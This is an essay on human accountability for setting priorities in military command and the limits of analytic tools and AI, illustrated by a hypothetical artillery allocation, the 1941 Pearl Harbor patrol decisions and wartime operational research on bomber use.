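# Who sets priorities in military command: human accountability and the limits of analytic tools

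## The claim that setting priorities is a human task in command

Military command is the legal authority to direct armed forces, together with responsibility for what they do. Commanders rarely have enough troops, aircraft, ammunition or time to meet every demand, so a large part of their job is setting priorities, or deciding which demands to meet first and which to meet late or not at all. Since the Second World War, staffs have used statistics, mathematics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) to help with these decisions. Many officers hold that such tools can inform the choice, but that a person must make it and answer for it.

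In a hypothetical case, a brigade has one artillery battery free for the next hour, and three battalions ask for it. The northern battalion is holding a bridge under attack, and the staff estimates that artillery fire would prevent 20 casualties there. The central battalion is about to assault a ridge, and artillery would raise its chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent. The southern battalion is guarding a road out of a town, where an hour of fire on the enemy's mortars would let 300 more civilians escape. If the battery splits its fire, the fire will be too weak to make a difference in any of the three places. Even if every estimate is exactly right, the brigade commander still has to decide which battalion gets the battery and which two go without.

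### Command and the duty to answer for it

Under the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Command authority comes with rank or assignment and is the lawful power to assign tasks and enforce orders. Commanders are responsible for their own decisions and for their subordinates' failures. They may delegate authority, but they remain responsible to the commander above them. The brigade commander could leave the decision about the battery to the artillery officer and would still have to explain the result to the division.

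Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision to an authority that can judge and sanction them. In *The Officer at Work*, a chapter on command for American officers, Swain and Pierce (2017) argue that authority, responsibility and accountability depend on one another. Nobody can be responsible for something they had no power to do, and it is hard to see what responsibility means if no sanction would follow a failure.

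Officers can also be punished outside the courts. In 1994 US Air Force aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. No one was criminally convicted. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, then reviewed the officers' careers and found performance evaluations that did not reflect the seriousness of the incident. He issued supplementary evaluations and took the responsible officers off flying duty for at least three years. In the Navy, Swain and Pierce note, superiors often remove officers from command and give no reason beyond "loss of confidence". These penalties depend on the officer having a rank, a career and a reputation to lose.

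Commanders set priorities mainly by naming a main effort, the unit or task that matters most to the mission at that moment and so has first call on guns, aircraft and supplies. The Marine Corps Association's *On Main Effort* connects the practice with the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's advice to strike where the enemy's mass is densest. Modern planners would rather hit a weak point, but they still concentrate most of their combat power against whatever they judge critical, which "forces every commander to prioritize".

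Setting priorities also means deciding where to commit less. The U.S. Army's *The Principles of War* (2022), an appendix to its operations manual, calls this "economy of force": there is seldom enough combat power to be strong everywhere, so the commander deliberately accepts risk in some places to be stronger in others. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, reported that the Army issued a new edition of the manual in March 2025, but the principle is much older than either edition. A brigade commander who named the ridge, the bridge and the town all as the main effort would not have set a priority. If the commander chooses the ridge, that means accepting more casualties at the bridge and getting fewer civilians out of the town.

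Army doctrine recognises a place for analysis. ADP 6-0 treats command as more art than science, and control as more science than art. Control is the regulation of forces to carry out the commander's intent. A staff can measure movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons, and the three estimates in the battery case are of this kind.

### Denzel's argument

Christopher Denzel, a US Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, has given the fullest recent statement of the view that setting priorities in command is a human task. He wrote *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) after he and his colleagues had used language models in their own planning, but he meant the argument to apply to any analytic tool. The argument concerns campaigns, the linked operations through which a headquarters pursues a larger aim.

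Denzel argues that planners on a campaign usually have a fair idea of what would be worth doing but struggle to decide what matters more when objectives compete, resources are finite and the enemy adapts. Nobody can prove such a decision correct in advance; they can only show that a plan is plausible if certain assumptions hold. More data eventually stops helping, because no amount of it can settle which risks are acceptable or which failures the force can absorb. "Priority is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority," Denzel writes, and he calls imposing priority an inherent and human function of command.

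He names three older aids to which the same limit applied. In intelligence preparation, staff analyse terrain, conditions and the enemy to set out what the enemy could do. Modelling uses numbers and rules to estimate the gains and losses from a course of action, meaning one complete option for carrying out the mission. Red-teaming means assigning people to play the enemy or argue against the prevailing assessment. He says of all three that "none displaced the requirement for accountable choice".

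Denzel also warns that staffs can avoid the choice by producing a plan with evenly weighted objectives and parallel lines of effort, which looks complete and which nobody will criticise. In the battery case, the schedule would give each battalion twenty minutes of fire. That is fair and easy to defend, but it probably fails at the bridge, on the ridge and on the road. It also spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody in particular has decided anything. A commander who names one main effort loses that protection, because everyone can trace the outcome to the decision.

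This argument gives two reasons, and they are not equally strong. The first is that the commander cannot know in advance how things will turn out. Better intelligence and better models reduce this uncertainty, sometimes by a lot, so it supports only a limit on analytic tools that shifts as they improve. The second is that someone has to decide how many soldiers a ridge is worth. Even a perfect forecast would not settle that question, which is why the battery case assumes one. Denzel's conclusion depends much more on the second reason than on the first.

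He also moves quickly from "an authority" to "human". The step is justified under present doctrine because only people hold command, but armed forces made that rule and could change it. The rule does not show that a machine could not rank the three requests.

### Three claims that travel together

Denzel makes a historical claim, a conceptual claim and a normative claim. Each could be true even if the others were false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

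Denzel claims that analytic tools have never removed the human choice of priorities, but offers no historical cases. The claim needs them, since a single clear counterexample would disprove it. It could also be true but hardly matter, because if a human signature on the order counts as a choice, then a person has chosen even if they saw only one option and had a minute to approve it.

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes this danger and distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An officer subject to automation bias sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has filtered out the alternatives before anyone looked, so the officer can only approve what is left. If the brigade's software had ranked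 the requests overnight and forwarded only the top one, the commander could have approved that request but would not have chosen which battalion came first.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue for the filter. Like Denzel, they are concerned about too much information, and they cite research in which more of it improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. However, their remedy is to have AI condense the flow of reports and give each commander only what that commander needs. This may well improve decisions, but it also moves some of the priority-setting into the design of the filter, which a history of the commander's own decisions would miss.

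The conceptual claim is that no analysis can yield a priority without a prior judgment of value. The battery case can demonstrate this. To rank the requests by calculation, the staff needs an objective function, the quantity to be maximised. The simplest is a score. The staff multiplies each benefit by a value weight, a number for how much that kind of benefit counts, and sends the guns where the score is highest. The table keeps the staff's estimates fixed (20 casualties spared, 30 percentage points of success, 300 civilians) and changes only the weights.

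| Weight per casualty spared | Weight per point of success | Weight per civilian | Score: bridge | Score: ridge | Score: road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | **60** | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | **60** | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | **60** |

Three sets of weights give three different winners from the same facts, and nothing in those facts favours one set over another. Setting every weight to 1 would not be neutral, because the result would still depend on the units. The road wins with 300 points when civilians are counted individually, but if a planner counted them in busloads of fifty, the road would score only 6 and the ridge would win with 30.

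The claim has limits. If one request beat the others on every criterion, any positive weights would put it first and the commander would have nothing to trade off. More importantly, the claim doesn't specify who supplies the weights or when. The division might have ordered the brigade to hold the bridge above all else. A contractor might have entered the weights years before, or an algorithm might have inferred them from what earlier commanders did. In each case the calculation would produce a priority by itself, using judgments other people had already made. Denzel says that no weighting scheme can replace the act of setting priorities. This seems too strong, since a commander who sets the weights after careful thought has set priorities. His objection does apply to a staff that leaves the weights at their defaults.

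Not all soldiers think of the main effort as something a commander asserts. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who both teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, describe an Anglo-American tradition in which planners break the enemy down into capabilities and vulnerabilities to discover the decisive point. They contrast it with a German tradition in which the commander establishes the decisive focus by judgment, in context and at the right moment. Denzel is plainly closer to the German tradition. The two are easier to reconcile than they seem, because analysis may well discover where an attack would do most harm once someone has decided its purpose. But an officer trained to look for the decisive point in the data will expect more from a better tool than Denzel does.

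The normative claim is that a human ought to make the choice, or at least ought to answer for it. These are different demands. The weaker one would let a commander hand the battery to a formula, just as the commander may hand it to the artillery officer, provided that the commander still answers for the result. The stronger one forbids the handover. Neither follows from the conceptual claim: that a value judgment must come from somewhere does not show that it must come from the person in command, on the day. (The philosophical arguments about responsibility are a separate matter.)

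Writers on the subject move between the claims without clearly saying so. In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, Shackelford and Lilly (2026), two US Army officers writing about logistics, conclude that "only a human commander can determine what must happen", which reads as a statement about what machines can do. Their supporting reasons are practical: clerks enter bad data, staffs have more information than they can handle, and units lack training on the systems. Those are good reasons for caution with the Army's current tools. Better tools and training would weaken each of them, but not the argument from value weights.

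Supporters of the normative claim also accept exceptions to it. Talbert accepts that in missile defence, or against a swarm of drones, machines may have to act faster than people can, and he wants efforts to protect human judgment to focus on deliberate strikes. The Institute for National Strategic Studies goes further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*. It recommends designing command structures around adaptive human–machine authority, which suggests a division of labour that shifts with circumstances.

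### Six questions for any case

Past decisions can test the historical claim directly. They also bear on the conceptual claim, because the records may show where the weights came from. They cannot prove what ought to happen, but they can show whether anyone was held accountable when a priority turned out badly. All of this requires knowing six things about a decision.

1. What was short? In the invented case it was an hour of one battery's fire. Without a real shortage there was no priority to set.
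2. Who competed for it? The three battalions did, and each had a sound request. Competitors who never got as far as asking count too.
3. What did the tool produce? A forecast, a ranking and a single recommendation leave very different amounts of work for the person who receives them. The brigade staff produced three estimates.
4. What did it leave open? Here it was the worth of a ridge against casualties and civilians. If the answer is "nothing", somebody had fixed the weights earlier, and it matters who.
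5. Who chose? This means the person who could have decided otherwise and knew of the alternatives, who may or may not be the person who signed.
6. Who answered? On paper it is always the commander. In practice an inquiry may settle on a subordinate, or on nobody, and where a tool had a large part in the decision the people who built it seldom appear before the inquiry at all.

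## Pearl Harbor, 1941: intelligence estimates and scarce patrol aircraft

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, killing 2,403 Americans and sinking or damaging eight battleships. Eight months earlier, two American air commanders in Hawaii had described a very similar attack in a staff paper. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army forces that protected it, had both received the paper. They did not have enough long-range aircraft to watch the sea in every direction, so someone had to decide how to use the aircraft available. Nine official investigations later tried to settle who was to blame for the result.

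### Intelligence preparation and the choices it leaves

The staff paper was an early relative of intelligence preparation. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3*, the Army's manual on the method, a staff works through four steps:

1. Define the operational environment. The staff decides how large an area matters, which features of it could affect the mission, and what it still needs to find out.
2. Describe the environment's effects. It works out how terrain, weather and the civilian population would help or hinder each side.
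3. Evaluate the threat. It lists the enemy's forces and studies how they usually fight.
4. Determine the enemy's courses of action. It sets out what the enemy could do with those forces in that place, and how likely each option is.

The results guide the search for more information. The Lightning Press' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield (IPB)*, a commercial summary of the doctrine, lists event templates among the usual products, which show where and when to look for signs that the enemy has chosen one course of action over another.

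The commander still has two choices to make, and one is which enemy action to plan against. Staffs normally present at least the most likely course and the most dangerous one, and a force that is short of troops or aircraft can't prepare fully for both. Commanders who always plan for the most likely course will occasionally suffer a disaster, while those who always plan for the most dangerous will wear out their forces guarding against attacks that never happen.

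The other choice is what to look for. Patrol aircraft, listening posts and translators are always scarce, so commanders name priority intelligence requirements, the few questions about the enemy or the surroundings that they most need answered before a coming decision. Examples would be whether a carrier force is within a day's steaming of Oahu and what the Japanese are building in the Marshall Islands. An aircraft sent to the Marshalls to answer the second question cannot help with the first.

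The U.S. Army had codified the method by 23 May 1989, the date of an edition of *FM 34-130* that was later replaced. In 1941 staffs used its forerunner, the staff estimate, a document with set headings that led from a description of the situation to a decision.

### The Martin-Bellinger estimate

Major General Frederick Martin commanded the Army's aircraft in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger commanded the Navy's patrol aircraft there. On 31 March 1941 they signed the Hawaiian Air Force's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), which historians call the Martin-Bellinger estimate. Its first three headings cover the situation, the opposing strengths and possible enemy action, which is roughly what the modern four steps cover. The last two, "Action open to us" and "Decisions", concern what the defenders should do.

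Martin and Bellinger noted that Japan had never declared war before attacking. They wrote that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters with no warning from American intelligence. They credited Japan with eight carriers and judged that "the most likely and dangerous form of attack" on Oahu would come from the air, probably from carriers that approached to within 300 miles. A dawn attack would probably achieve complete surprise despite any patrols, and the defending fighters would be slow to take off. But the Americans would then have all day to hunt for the carriers. After a dusk attack the carriers could escape overnight, but they would have to approach in daylight.

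This was a very good forecast, but Martin and Bellinger left out an important point, the effect of wind on a carrier's approach. A carrier has to steam into the wind to launch and recover its aircraft, and the prevailing wind at Oahu is from the northeast. Carriers to the north could therefore recover their aircraft while heading for home. Bellinger made this point to Congress after the war, when he called the north and northwest the most vital sectors. Gannon (1994), in *Reopen the Kimmel Case*, a historian's defence of the admiral, points out that neither "north" nor "northwest" appears in the 1941 estimate, and that no record shows Bellinger raising the matter with Kimmel. Yet Bellinger's operations officer testified that in drills the readiest squadron always took the northwest. The effect of wind belongs in the second of the modern steps, and a staff that worked through those steps might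 have reported it to the commander.

Kimmel and Short also had a ranking of the dangers, which the Navy secretary had drawn up and both commanders received soon after they took command. *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of the case by Under Secretary of Defense Edwin Dorn, reproduces the list. It placed air bombing first and attack by torpedo aircraft second, ahead of sabotage and submarines. In December the defences were readiest for sabotage and submarines. Kimmel's ships had orders to attack any suspicious submarine contact. Short ordered an alert against sabotage, and his aircraft stood wing to wing in the open while the shelters built to protect them from bombs were empty.

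The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period*, part of its 1944 inquiry, contrasts the estimate with later testimony from the men who had written or received it. Martin told the board that he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short had. Kimmel told it that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an attack on Pearl Harbor, by air or otherwise.

Martin and Bellinger had ranked the ways Japan might attack Oahu, but they had not estimated how likely an attack there was. By late November nearly everyone in Washington and Hawaii expected Japan to strike first in the Far East. Captain Charles McMorris, Kimmel's war plans officer, assured him on 27 November that there was no prospect of an air attack. The commanders planned for an invasion somewhere in Southeast Asia rather than a raid on Oahu, which seemed a less likely but more dangerous possibility. Dorn thinks they were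 wrong to consider only Japan's presumed intentions and ignore its capabilities. Critics found the same fault in Israeli intelligence after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Martin and Bellinger proposed a scale of readiness and described the drawbacks of its various levels, but did not claim to settle how ready the defences should be. A letter gave the share of aircraft ready for action, from A for all of them to E for none, and a number gave the notice they would need, from 1 for a few minutes to 5 for four hours.

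| Setting | Aircraft ready | Notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | All | 4 minutes for fighters, 15 for other types | Possible only for a short time, after a period of reduced flying |
| B-1 or B-2 | Half | Up to 30 minutes | Crews soon lose their fitness for air action |
| Any letter with 1, 2 or 3 | Varies | Up to 1 hour | Cuts into essential training |
| C or D with 4 or 5 | A quarter or an eighth | 2 to 4 hours | Little harm to normal training |

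The senior Army and Navy officers present were to choose the readiness level based on the information they had that day. On 7 December the Army's fighters were at four hours' notice, the slowest level on the scale.

### What 49 aircraft could search

To stop a dawn raid, patrols had to find the carriers the day before. Ships steaming at 25 knots cover 300 nautical miles in a twelve-hour night, so a force planning to launch at dawn from 300 miles away would be about 600 miles away at dusk. American planners wanted a margin beyond that. Gannon gives the necessary patrol radius as 800 nautical miles. Colonel William Farthing, who commanded an Army bomber group in Hawaii, put it at 833 in a plan he drafted for Martin in August 1941. He thought patrols would be effective only if they searched in every direction.

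According to Gannon, a single search of the full circle took 84 aircraft, each flying for 16 hours. Each aircraft covered a wedge a little over 4 degrees wide, or about 60 miles across at a distance of 800 miles. Neither the aircraft nor the crews could make such a flight every day, so a continuous search needed a much larger fleet. Kimmel told Congress it would have taken 250 aircraft, and Bellinger said about 200. In the first week of December the Navy had 49 serviceable Catalinas, its long-range flying boats, on Oahu, and the Army had six B-17 bombers that could help. Proportionally, 49 aircraft could have kept up a search of about 70 degrees on Kimmel's figure, or about 90 on Bellinger's.

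In March, Martin and Bellinger thought a daily search of the full circle was desirable but wrote that the force could keep it up for only "a very short period". They therefore advised against starting one unless other intelligence showed that a raid was probable "within rather narrow time limits".

Kimmel also planned to use the Catalinas in a raid on the Japanese-held Marshall Islands, which the Pacific war plan required the fleet to carry out within 13 days of the start of a war. The flying boats would take part from forward bases, and their crews were training for this and preparing men for new squadrons. Spare parts were scarce, cracked engine sections had grounded many aircraft, and there were no spare crews. On 27 November Washington sent Kimmel a message it described as a "war warning". McMorris later testified that Kimmel's staff then carefully considered whether to fly patrols. They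 concluded that searches with so few aircraft would be largely token, that training would suffer heavily, and that many of the Catalinas would need engine overhauls just when the fleet needed them most. Kimmel and Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the commandant of the naval district, decided to continue training until they had more aircraft or more information.

Under an agreement of April 1941, Bloch was responsible for long-range reconnaissance from Oahu, but he depended on the fleet for the aircraft. The commandant's office had pointed out in an earlier U.S. Navy letter that it would have to ask for whatever aircraft the fleet could spare for distant reconnaissance. In practice, Bloch could search only if Kimmel gave up aircraft he wanted for the Marshalls.

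Other scarce intelligence resources were also directed away from Oahu. The National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018), an account of a spy flight that never took place, describes how Lieutenant Commander Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, pressed the Army to look as widely as possible over the Marshalls, Truk and Ponape. Layton also thought that any attack on Oahu would come from the Marshalls, to the southwest. Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists to read all the Japanese traffic, and Dorn records that they put diplomatic messages ahead of military ones. These priorities were reasonable, but following them would not have revealed a fleet north of Hawaii.

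To calculate whether to search, Kimmel's staff would have needed four numbers: *p*, the chance of a raid in the next few days; *q*, the chance that the search would find it in time; *L*, the loss that a warning would prevent; and *C*, the harm the search would do to the war plan. Searching is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. They had enough aircraft to search about a fifth of the circle and no idea where to look, so *q* was at best about 0.2. If Kimmel thought that losing much of his battle fleet would be 20 times as bad as spoiling the raid on the Marshalls, he should have searched only if the chance of an attack was above 25 per cent. At 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Better intelligence could have improved *p* and *q*, but the choice of 20 or 100 is a value judgment, and the Martin-Bellinger estimate contains no such judgment.

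The most disputed part of the case is whether Kimmel could have improved *q* by choosing a sector. Admiral Ernest King, who became chief of naval operations in 1942, argued that Kimmel should at least have covered the more dangerous directions, though he did not say which those were. Kimmel replied that an enemy who learned of the search plan would approach from another side. His successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, made the same point a month after the attack. Changing the search direction at random would have met this objection, but on Kimmel's figures the search would still have missed about four raids out of five. The American officers who favoured a particular sector also disagreed about which one. Layton and Vice Admiral William Halsey expected an attack from the southwest, the attacking force in a 1938 American exercise had approached from the northwest, and the Japanese came from due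 north.

### Who answered for it

Navy Secretary Frank Knox flew to Hawaii the day after the attack. On 16 December, after consulting President Roosevelt, he and War Secretary Henry Stimson relieved Kimmel and Short of their commands. Loss of confidence was sufficient grounds, so nobody had to prove misconduct first. Both officers returned to their permanent two-star ranks and retired within three months.

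Roosevelt then appointed the Roberts Commission (1942), under the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, to find out whether derelictions of duty or errors of judgment had contributed to Japan's success. The commission interviewed 127 witnesses in Hawaii and Washington and found both commanders in dereliction of duty. This became the most famous charge against Kimmel, but it rested on the narrow grounds that neither man had consulted the other about what the warnings meant and what defences they required. Short had assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols and apparently never asked. The charge did not rest on Kimmel's decision to save the Catalinas for the Marshalls.

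The Navy Court of Inquiry, which sat in 1944, examined that decision. It found that the lack of patrols was "the result of a military decision", which Kimmel had reached after much deliberation and with experienced advisers. It concluded that no one in the Navy had committed an offence or deserved serious blame. King disagreed. He thought that Kimmel and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations in 1941, had lacked the superior judgment their posts demanded. James Forrestal, who had succeeded Knox, agreed with King and called the missing patrols Kimmel's "most grievous failure". According to Kimmel, King told him that December that he hadn't read the court testimony. If so, the most serious official criticism of how Kimmel used his aircraft came partly from someone who had not studied his reasons.

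The Army Pearl Harbor Board, also in 1944, criticised the secretary of state and the Army chief of staff, General George Marshall, as well as Short. The Army's chief lawyer thought Short's mistakes were honest, not criminal. In *No Court-Martial* (1944), a report in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, Stimson calls Short's loss of command a serious result for an officer with such a good record, and "sufficient action".

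Congress then held its own inquiry. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack examined 43 witnesses in 70 days of public hearings and used the records of seven earlier investigations, according to its *Introductory Statement*. In July 1946 the committee concluded that the commanders had failed, among other things, to run "a more effective reconnaissance within the limits of their equipment". But it called their mistakes "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty".

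Dereliction means failing to do one's duty, while an officer who considers a matter that was theirs to decide and decides it badly makes an error of judgment. "Error of judgment" is usually the better description when a commander has weighed two real needs and chosen the wrong one. The penalty is then likely to be professional, as it was here, with the loss of the command and the rank that went with it.

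Even that penalty lasted unusually long. In 1947 Congress allowed officers to move up on the retired list to the highest rank they had held in the war. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Pearl Harbor* (2021) notes that Kimmel and Short were apparently the only officers of the war who never did. Their families kept asking for the promotions, and in 1995 the Pentagon had Dorn review the question. He found that many people shared responsibility for the disaster, that the two commanders were still accountable, and that there was no compelling reason to promote them. HistoryNet's *Kimmel, Short, and Pearl Harbor* criticises his review as a five-week effort that turned up little new. The Senate sided with the families in May 1999, when it said in an amendment reproduced in the Congressional Record (1999) that excluding only these two men perpetuated a "myth" of dereliction.

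### The defence that Washington withheld intelligence and aircraft

Kimmel's defenders argue that he made his choice without information and aircraft that Washington could have given him. American codebreakers could read Japanese diplomatic messages, and in October 1941 the Army translated one that told the consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where each ship lay in Pearl Harbor. Nobody sent it to Kimmel, who told Congress that if he had seen it he would have put the war plan aside and ordered a full search. His own codebreakers couldn't have found it, because the Hawaiian unit worked mainly on Japanese naval communications, as a naval inquiry recorded in *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*. The 100 new Catalina patrol planes he had been expecting also never arrived. Officials in Washington had already put the Atlantic and the Philippines ahead of Hawaii before Kimmel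 set his own priorities.

This defence is stronger than its critics usually allow. Martin and Bellinger had advised against a full search unless other intelligence pointed to a raid, and Kimmel followed that advice. Their plan could work only if whoever had such intelligence passed it on.

The critics reply that the message might not have changed anything. The historian Gordon Prange and his co-authors, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, object that the defence assumes Kimmel and Short would have seen implications in these messages that the authorities in Washington missed. Dorn adds that a list of ships' berths might only have strengthened the two commanders' suspicion of sabotage, and that no commander in war ever has enough information or resources. Kimmel also had other warnings. On 2 December he learned that American intelligence had lost track of four Japanese carriers, whose radios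 had been silent for weeks. He assumed that they were in home waters and did not tell Short.

I have no way to settle that counterfactual, and neither had the inquiries.

 

The shortage of Catalinas was a good reason not to search 360 degrees of ocean every day, but it does not explain the failure to use other resources fully. Six mobile radar sets were working on Oahu, but Short used them only for training. One of them picked up the Japanese aircraft 50 minutes before they struck, and the Army mistook the planes for American ones. Ammunition for the Army's mobile anti-aircraft guns was in storage. The fleet's cruisers carried floatplanes and its destroyers could have stood watch out at sea, but apparently nobody considered using them for reconnaissance. Dorn's best point is that Kimmel could have searched part of the ocean even if he could not search all of it. He concedes that different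 choices might not have found the Japanese fleet or stopped the attack, and claims only that they could have reduced the losses.

### Three standards for judging a commander

Dorn applied the strictest standard, under which a commander is accountable for everything the unit does or fails to do. If a ship runs aground, its captain answers for it even if he was asleep. By this standard, Kimmel and Short had to answer for the disaster whether or not their choices were reasonable. The standard is meant for deciding who should hold a command and would be harsh if used to decide who should go to prison.

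The case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita established that a commander may be guilty of what he failed to prevent as well as of what he ordered, although it concerned atrocities and not the use of scarce aircraft. In December 1945 an American military commission in Manila sentenced him to death for failing to control troops who murdered thousands of civilians in the Philippines. He was not charged with ordering the killings. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the law of war requires commanders to take such measures as are within their power, and appropriate in the circumstances, to control their troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and organisation and were now condemning him for losing control.

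The Rendulic ruling protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he had the population removed and their homes destroyed. The pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg decided that the destruction may not have been necessary, but acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have led him honestly to believe that it was. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes. Whether this test suits a commander who relied on an AI system is a separate question.

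Kimmel's decision about the Catalinas looks defensible given what he knew on 6 December. He had a war plan to carry out, too few aircraft for a proper search and a warning that named places thousands of miles away. Halsey thought any admiral "worth his stars" would have done the same. But a ruling that protects an officer from conviction does not entitle him to keep a fleet. Admiral Carlisle Trost, a later chief of naval operations, drew this distinction in 1988 when he declined to support Kimmel's promotion on the grounds that a fault too slight to punish may still be serious enough to rule out a reward.

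Kimmel lost his command nine days after the attack. Knox was the only investigator who had interviewed him by then, and Knox's inquiry took less than a week. Kimmel asked for a court-martial, where he could have called witnesses and cross-examined others, but the government never gave him one. A trial would almost certainly have revealed that the United States was reading Japan's codes.

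## Heavy bombers, 1942 to 1944: operational research and rival uses of one force

Kimmel's staff weighed patrols against the war plan without quantifying either, but in 1942 scientists in London were calculating how best to use another scarce resource, four-engined bombers. Aircraft such as the American B-24 Liberator could reach targets deep in Germany and, with extra fuel tanks, protect convoys in the mid-Atlantic. The British had too few to do both well. Most of the calculations favoured moving a few squadrons to the Atlantic, yet the move took about eighteen months. By 1944 the Allies had far more bombers but very little time, and two groups of analysts gave General Dwight Eisenhower opposite advice about what to bomb before the Normandy landings.

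### The origins of operational research

Operational research uses data and mathematics to compare ways of using forces. A. P. Rowe coined the term in 1937 for work at Bawdsey, a Royal Air Force (RAF) research station, on fitting radar into Britain's fighter defences. During the war the RAF gave its fighter, bomber and coastal commands their own sections of scientists. American analysts later applied related methods to whole wars, including the Vietnam War.

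Patrick Blackett, a physicist who later won the Nobel Prize, fought at Jutland in the First World War. According to a Naval Submarine League book review, he worked on London's air defence before turning to the war against Germany's U-boats. He led the research section of Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping, and then moved to the Admiralty. *The Origins of OR*, a history from INFORMS, the American professional society for operational research, lists two memoranda, from 1941 and 1943, in which he explained the method.

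Aircraft usually caught a U-boat on the surface or just as it dived, and one early problem was that their depth charges exploded too deep to destroy it there. Depth charges that reliably exploded at 25 feet entered service in October 1942. Everyone involved wanted to sink more U-boats per attack, so there was little left to argue about once the scientists knew where the targets were.

Deciding where to send the aircraft was harder, because Coastal Command and Bomber Command wanted them for different purposes. A scientist inside one command also tended to take its purpose as given. The Royal Air Force's official history of operational research lists the subjects that Bomber Command's section studied, including navigation aids, collisions and evasive action. In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, an interview about his wartime work there, Freeman Dyson recalled that the command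 needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and said that nobody ever did, though Blackett would have.

### What one Liberator could do

The dispute concerned the "air gap", a stretch of the Atlantic about 300 miles wide and 600 miles long that ordinary land-based aircraft could not reach. *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"* (Goette, 2005) explains that U-boats gathered there because they could stay on the surface, where they could keep up with a convoy and mass for a night attack. An aircraft overhead could save ships without sinking any U-boats, because it forced them to dive, and underwater they were several knots slower and soon lost contact with the convoy.

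In a paper for a Cabinet committee meeting on 5 February 1943, Blackett estimated what a single Liberator would achieve over an average service life of 45 sorties. The mathematician MacKay (2023) sets out the arithmetic in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, an account of the paper.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ships lost per day without air cover | 75 ships in 43 days | 1.74 |
| Ships lost per day with air cover | 24 ships in 38 days | 0.63 |
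| Ships saved per day of cover | 1.74 − 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Sorties per day of cover | 147 sorties in 38 days | 3.9 |
| Sorties needed to save one ship | 3.9 ÷ 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Ships saved by forcing U-boats to dive | 45 sorties ÷ 3.5 | 13 |
| U-boats sunk | 45 sorties × 43 attacks in 147 sorties × 8% success | 1 |
| Ships saved by sinking that U-boat | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| **Ships saved by one Liberator** | 13 + 3 | **16** |

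Several of these numbers are uncertain. MacKay could not trace the source of Blackett's figure of three ships per U-boat. The convoys with air cover may also have met fewer U-boats or worse weather, in which case the aircraft saved fewer ships than the comparison suggests. Even if air cover accounted for only half of the difference in losses, one Liberator would still have saved nine or ten ships. More importantly, the figures describe a period when most convoys had no air cover in the gap. Once enough aircraft were on patrol, each extra one would have saved fewer ships.

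MacKay points out that the paper did not compare this with bombing Germany. Blackett made that comparison in recollections published in 1953, using more cautious figures. He estimated that the aircraft saved at least half a dozen ships in a life of about 30 sorties. If it had bombed Berlin instead, he wrote, it would have dropped less than 100 tons of bombs, killed a couple of dozen people at most and destroyed some houses. He thought nobody would dispute that saving the ships did more for the Allied war effort.

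Ships and houses can't be measured in a common unit, so weighing one against the other was still a judgment of value. It was an easy one, because the bombers depended on the convoys for fuel. By mid-December 1942 Britain had about 300,000 tons of commercial bunker fuel and was using about 130,000 tons a month. If U-boats had sunk enough tankers, Bomber Command could not have flown. Even an officer who cared only about bombing Germany therefore had good reason to give up a few squadrons to protect the convoys.

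### The dispute over bombing cities

The supporters of bombing also had a calculation. Lord Cherwell, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, was Prime Minister Winston Churchill's friend and scientific adviser. On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a minute on what bombers could do to German towns. According to Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, the government was then debating whether to shrink the RAF to give more to the Army and Navy.

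Cherwell also estimated what one bomber could do before it was lost. It would fly about 14 sorties and drop about 40 tons of bombs. The German raids on Britain suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless, so one bomber could make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Cherwell wrote that if half of their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, about a third of the German population would lose their homes, which he thought would break their spirit.

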